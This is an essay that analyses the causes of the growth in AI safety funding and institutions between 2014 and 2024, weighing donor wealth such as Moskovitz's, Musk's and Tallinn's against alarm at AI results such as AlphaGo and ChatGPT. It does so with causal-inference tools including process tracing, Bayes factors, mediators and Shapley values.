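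Money for operations was scarce even when total funding was ample. Gaensbauer reported that Niel Bowerman, the assistant director of FHI, had said the institute received most of its funding for research only and depended more on private donors to pay for operations. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described the same difficulty at the Cambridge centre on existential risk and the new Leverhulme Centre. But small donors could easily conclude that the field had enough money. One of them, Topher Hallquist, wrote that Musk's $10 million had made him cautious about giving to organisations that worked on existential risk, and that there was a strong case for waiting to see what came of it.

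Pay is another measure of scarcity. Other things being equal, wages tend to fall when more workers become available and rise when more employers want them. OpenAI raised its founding researchers' pay by $100,000 a year on hearing that DeepMind would bid to keep them, so machine-learning researchers were clearly scarce. But these companies wanted people to build AI, so their bidding is weak evidence of how many employers wanted safety researchers. MIRI, which did safety research, had more mathematicians willing to join than it could pay for.

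Even a clear shortage of money or people would not settle why the field grew, because alarm about AI can lead donors to give more than researchers can use, or researchers to apply for more than donors will give. FLI's applications are especially hard to interpret because nearly 300 teams applied after Musk gave the money, so many of the applications were a response to it. The scarcity test identifies what was holding the field back in 2016, chiefly a shortage of projects that large donors believed in, but not what had made the money or the applicants plentiful.

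### Process tracing

Process tracing tests a causal claim about a single case by looking for evidence that should exist if the claim is true. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts such tests by what passing or failing them shows. A claim must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing doesn't confirm it. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports a claim, while failing one weakens it only somewhat. Some evidence is too weak to eliminate a claim or strongly support it, and a single piece of evidence rarely confirms one explanation and eliminates all the others.

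Collier illustrates the tests with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer dies. One suspect carried a heavy stick that could have been the murder weapon. He therefore passes a hoop test and remains a suspect, though many innocent people carry heavy sticks. The stable boy's supper of curried mutton contained opium, and a maid had brought it from the trainer's house. This is smoking-gun evidence that the plot began in the trainer's household.

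The claim that AlphaGo led Altman and Musk to found OpenAI is a good candidate for a hoop test, because it can be true only if they knew about the program's success before they agreed on the project. They agreed in June 2015, and AlphaGo first beat a professional that October. The claim could still be true only if somebody had told them about an earlier version, and nothing in the released emails suggests this.

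The closest thing to direct evidence of a supply-side cause is Holden Karnofsky's statement that the publication and reception of *Superintelligence* gave him his most dramatic reason to think experts had no good answer to MIRI. If the book's reception had not influenced him, he would probably have had little reason to describe his surprise at it in such detail, since advances in AI would have been a more respectable explanation. But he wrote this two years after the book came out, and his note of June 2014 shows that he was already leaning the same way.

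The value of such a statement depends heavily on who is judging. López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026) show this in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* with an invented study of how a democracy collapsed. The researcher has twelve pieces of evidence. Nine favour her explanation, including a secret memo that amounts to a smoking gun, and three favour a rival. She thinks the memo is 50 times likelier to exist if her explanation is right than if the rival is, and each other piece is five times likelier under the explanation it favours. Multiplying the ratios for her explanation and dividing by those for the rival gives a Bayes factor of 156,250, meaning the evidence is that many times more probable under her explanation. A colleague who puts the memo at only twice as likely and each other piece at one and a half times gets about 15 from the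 same evidence.

The same arithmetic applies to Karnofsky. A reader who starts out 50 per cent sure that the book's reception influenced him should end up about 98 per cent sure if they think his statement was 50 times as likely with that influence as without it, and 67 per cent sure if they think it was only twice as likely. The reader can't tell from the document alone which ratio is right.

López and colleagues propose counting pieces of evidence instead of weighing each one. When a researcher has found nine pieces that favour her explanation and three that favour a rival, they treat these twelve as a sample of all the evidence she could have found. They then compare how probable that split would be if most of the full set favoured her explanation with how probable it would be if most did not. The split favours her explanation by about 21 to 1, or by less than 3 to 1 under the assumption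 most generous to the rival.

Counting would be less useful for AI safety because GiveWell's progress reports, Open Philanthropy's announcements and Karnofsky's personal account all report the thinking of the same few people. Counting them separately would exaggerate how much evidence there is. The method also assumes that only one of the two explanations can be true. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with a better account of how rival explanations can relate, in which only some exclude each other. Good Ventures' money and a fear of deep learning could easily have contributed together to the growth of AI safety institutions.

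Better evidence probably exists in private files. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers were estimating when transformative AI might arrive during the months when AlphaGo was in the news. If drafts from before and after January 2016 survive, a sudden shift toward earlier arrival would be strong evidence of a capability shock. DeepMind's files may also show when it decided to hire more safety researchers. If it approved the jobs before the match in Seoul, the match can't have been the reason for them.

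### When a shock works through a book

Even if Karnofsky's account is right, it doesn't explain why *Superintelligence* was so well received. In the same Open Philanthropy document, he lists growing excitement about deep learning among his other reasons for changing his mind. If that excitement also made readers more receptive to Bostrom, some of the book's influence was an effect of AI progress.

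Comparing people who reacted to the book in the same way, to see whether those who followed AI more closely gave more, would give the wrong answer. To take invented numbers, suppose that 50 of 100 possible donors follow AI research. Thirty of those 50 take the book seriously, compared with ten of the 50 who don't follow AI. Half of the people who take the book seriously give money, and nobody else does.

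| Invented example | Take the book seriously | Give money |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people who follow AI research | 30 | 15 |
| 50 people who don't | 10 | 5 |

Following AI research triples the number of donors, from five to fifteen. But among people who take the book seriously, half give whether or not they follow AI research, and nobody else gives. Comparing only people with the same view of the book will therefore hide the effect of following AI research, because the whole effect comes from leading more people to take the book seriously.

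Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, explain that holding a mediator fixed blocks the effect the researcher wants to measure, and that holding fixed something the mediator causes partly blocks it. If the book encouraged people to sign the open letter of January 2015, comparing only people who signed would also hide some of the effect of AI progress.

The error can be worse if something else influences both the mediator and the outcome. Suppose that friends of Jaan Tallinn were more likely both to take the book seriously and to give. Among people who took it seriously, those who hadn't followed AI research would more often be Tallinn's friends, because without that friendship they would have been less likely to take it seriously. They would also give more because of the friendship, so following AI research would appear to make people less generous.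 According to *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a hidden influence of this kind can produce an apparent direct effect where there is none.

Measuring the full effect of AI progress requires estimating how the book would have fared if deep learning had never worked. Two earlier cases offer rough comparisons. MIRI had little success with similar arguments before 2012, which suggests that conditions had changed by 2014, but by then someone different was also making the arguments. Stuart Russell was already respected when he raised the subject in his 1994 textbook, and no institutions followed. His case is slightly better evidence that AI progress mattered, though one textbook chapter is a much weaker stimulus than a bestseller devoted to the full argument.

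One supply-side cause can also work through another. The open letter helped persuade Musk to give, his gift paid for FLI's competition, and the competition gave Open Philanthropy its first opportunity to make a grant. Controlling for Musk's gift would therefore hide most of the letter's effect on that grant.

### Comparison cases

Open Philanthropy's grants for biosecurity and farm animal welfare also grew in these years, and AI results could not have prompted the grants for farm animal welfare. Both programmes shared a source of money, staff and method with the AI safety programme, so the growth common to all three probably came from these shared factors. Farm animal welfare is the cleaner comparison because it had no shock of its own, while biosecurity may have had one in the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014.

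The comparison suggests that Open Philanthropy would have given more to its chosen causes in 2016 whatever happened in AI, but it doesn't explain why AI rose in rank. Staff placed AI below biosecurity in March 2015, and 14 months later they were planning to spend more senior time on it than on any other cause. Something specific to AI must account for this. It could have been a capability shock, Musk's competition, the advisers' arguments or the lack of other large donors.

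Earlier donations show what money did before most AI researchers took the danger seriously. *Timeline of AI safety* names Thiel and Tallinn as key funders of the field between 2000 and 2012. Their support kept MIRI going, but by 2014 the field still consisted mainly of two small institutes. This is some evidence that money alone does little, though the sums were small. The two men have given MIRI about $3.3 million in total, roughly what the whole field spent in 2015. Nobody gave AI safety $5 million a year in 2008, so the early record can't show what a large donor would have achieved.

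Cryptocurrency provides a better test, because its price has very little to do with how well AI works. Prices rose steeply in 2017, and people who had become rich from cryptocurrency gave to MIRI. In 2021 Tallinn's grant-making, much of it for AI safety, rose to between $15 million and $20 million a year. *Timeline of AI safety* attributes this mostly to the price of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, together with a pledge he made in 2020. These gifts show that new wealth can increase funding for AI safety without a capability shock.

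The cryptocurrency years don't show that new wealth can start a field. Tallinn had accepted the argument for AI safety more than a decade earlier, and by 2021 there were many organisations for him to support, so his giving could rise with his wealth. Moskovitz's wealth also rose between 2012 and 2015, but Karnofsky was still making up his mind for most of that time. AI also advanced during the cryptocurrency years. OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model much more capable than its predecessors, in 2020, and some of the organisations that grew quickly in 2021 may owe more to that than to Tallinn.

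In November 2022, funding for AI safety fell while alarm about AI rose. The FTX Future Fund, financed by wealth from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had given about $32 million to AI safety between February and August. FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund closed, and some grantees had to return their grants. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of the same month. AI safety should have shrunk in 2023 if funding mattered most, and grown if alarm did.

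Support for AI safety grew, and much of the new support came from governments. Britain promised £100 million for a task force on advanced AI, which became its AI Safety Institute, and the United States set up its own institute. Philanthropic funding also continued, with Open Philanthropy giving about $46 million to AI safety in 2023 and about $64 million in 2024. The main funders' grants for 2024 totaled roughly $111 million, about seventeen times Farquhar's total for 2016, even though the 2024 figure excludes what companies spent on their own safety staff.

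This is the best evidence in the field's history that a capability shock can create institutions. It also shows that alarm can lead to new sources of money when an old one disappears. But ChatGPT was a very different shock from anything in 2014 or 2015. Millions of people could use it themselves, and ministers could read about its effects in the newspapers, whereas the earlier deep-learning results had mostly impressed specialists. By 2022 there were also rich donors, research groups and experienced advisers ready to respond, many of whom had entered the field during or after the earlier growth.

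Staffing data are too poor to add much to the 2022 comparison. By early 2025, more than 200 researchers listed AI safety as an interest on their Google Scholar profiles, whereas the four best-known technical groups employed about a dozen safety researchers at the end of 2016. The profiles are self-reported and don't show when or why each person took up the subject.

### How much of the growth was due to money?

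The comparison cases suggest that money and worry each have the most effect when the other is present. Another invented example shows why this makes it hard to divide the credit between them. Suppose spending on AI safety is 1 when there is neither new money nor alarm at an AI result. The other combinations are as follows.

| Invented spending | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **No new money** | 1 | 2 |
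| **New money** | 1 | 6 |

With money alone, spending stays at 1, because a rich foundation that sees no danger funds something else. With alarm alone, spending rises to 2, as a few professors and small donors contribute what they can. With both, it reaches 6, a total gain of 5.

If the money arrives before the alarm, spending stays at 1 until the alarm raises it to 6, so money adds 0 and alarm adds 5. If the alarm comes first, it raises spending from 1 to 2, and the money then raises it to 6, so alarm adds 1 and money adds 4. Spending ends at 6 either way, but money's share of the gain is zero in the first case and four-fifths in the second.

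One solution is to average each cause's contribution over all possible orders, which assigns 2 to money and 3 to alarm. This average is called the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) recommends it because it removes the arbitrary choice of order. The shares add up to the total, and a cause that never makes a difference gets a share of zero.

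The Shapley value divides credit fairly between causes, but it doesn't measure what would have happened if one of them had been missing. In the example, it assigns 40 per cent of the gain to money and 60 per cent, or 3, to alarm. Without the money, the field would have gained only 1, and without the alarm it would have gained nothing.

The shares also depend on how many causes one counts. Suppose that the new money in the example works only if trained people are also available, and that the two count as separate causes. Spending reaches 6 only when money, people and alarm are all present. It is 2 when alarm is present with at most one of the others, and 1 without alarm. Averaging over the six possible orders gives money and people 1.33 each and alarm 2.33. The supply side's share has risen from 40 to 53 per cent only because its parts are now counted separately. The real dispute is very open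 to this problem, since the supply-side explanations include money, people and arguments as separate causes, with the money divided again by donor.

Historians often ask which of several causes mattered most. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) cite nine works by philosophers who think that one thing can be more of a cause than another, so that it makes sense to ask whether nationalism or militarism did more to cause the First World War. One of those philosophers has a definition that suits the AI safety case well. Northcott (2008), in *Weighted Explanations in History*, defines the strength of a cause as

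E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W),

where E is the size of the effect, C₁ is the cause as it actually was, C₀ is some alternative to it, and W is everything else, which stays the same. A match produces a flame only if W includes oxygen. In the invented example, money has a strength of 4 when there is alarm and 0 when there isn't.

By this definition, when both causes are present and the gain is 5, money is responsible for 4 and alarm for all 5, which together make 180 per cent of the gain. Northcott sees no contradiction, because several causes can each be responsible for most of an effect. Each figure measures how much smaller the gain would have been without one of the causes, so the two need not add up to 100 per cent.

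The choice of C₀ matters just as much. The Moskovitz fortune was a strong cause of Open Philanthropy's AI grants if the alternative is no Good Ventures, but it hardly mattered if the alternative is a fortune half the size, which would easily have paid for them. People who disagree about whether Facebook wealth caused the field's growth may only be comparing it with different alternatives.

Medical researchers have the same trouble when they estimate how much of a disease each cause accounts for. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example with two workplace hazards that never affect the same person. One reaches 20 per cent of people and doubles their risk of cancer, and the other reaches 30 per cent and triples it. When calculated separately, the hazards appear to cause about 17 and 37.5 per cent of cancers, or 54 per cent in total, but together they cause about 44 per cent.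 In other cases the separate figures can add up to more than 100 per cent.

Dividing an effect among its causes makes least sense when the effect needs all of them at once. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* uses tuberculosis as an example. Nobody gets the disease without the bacterium, but the bacterium alone isn't enough, and overcrowding may be the last condition needed. It would be pointless to say that a patient's illness was 70 per cent bacterium and 30 per cent overcrowding. It would be similarly pointless to divide up the credit for a new research centre that needed a worried donor, a persuasive argument and a willing professor.

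Every dollar of spending belongs to one budget category, so academic research can be said to account for 37 per cent of the rise in spending in 2016. But that research depended on Musk's gift, FLI's competition, researchers who would apply, and whatever had worried Musk, so the same 37 per cent could be credited to each of them.

Dates still show that AlphaGo caused at most about a third of the rise between 2014 and 2016. Supply-side causes can also help explain that third, since any researcher DeepMind hired because of the match also needed a salary, the right training and some reason to think the work was worth doing.
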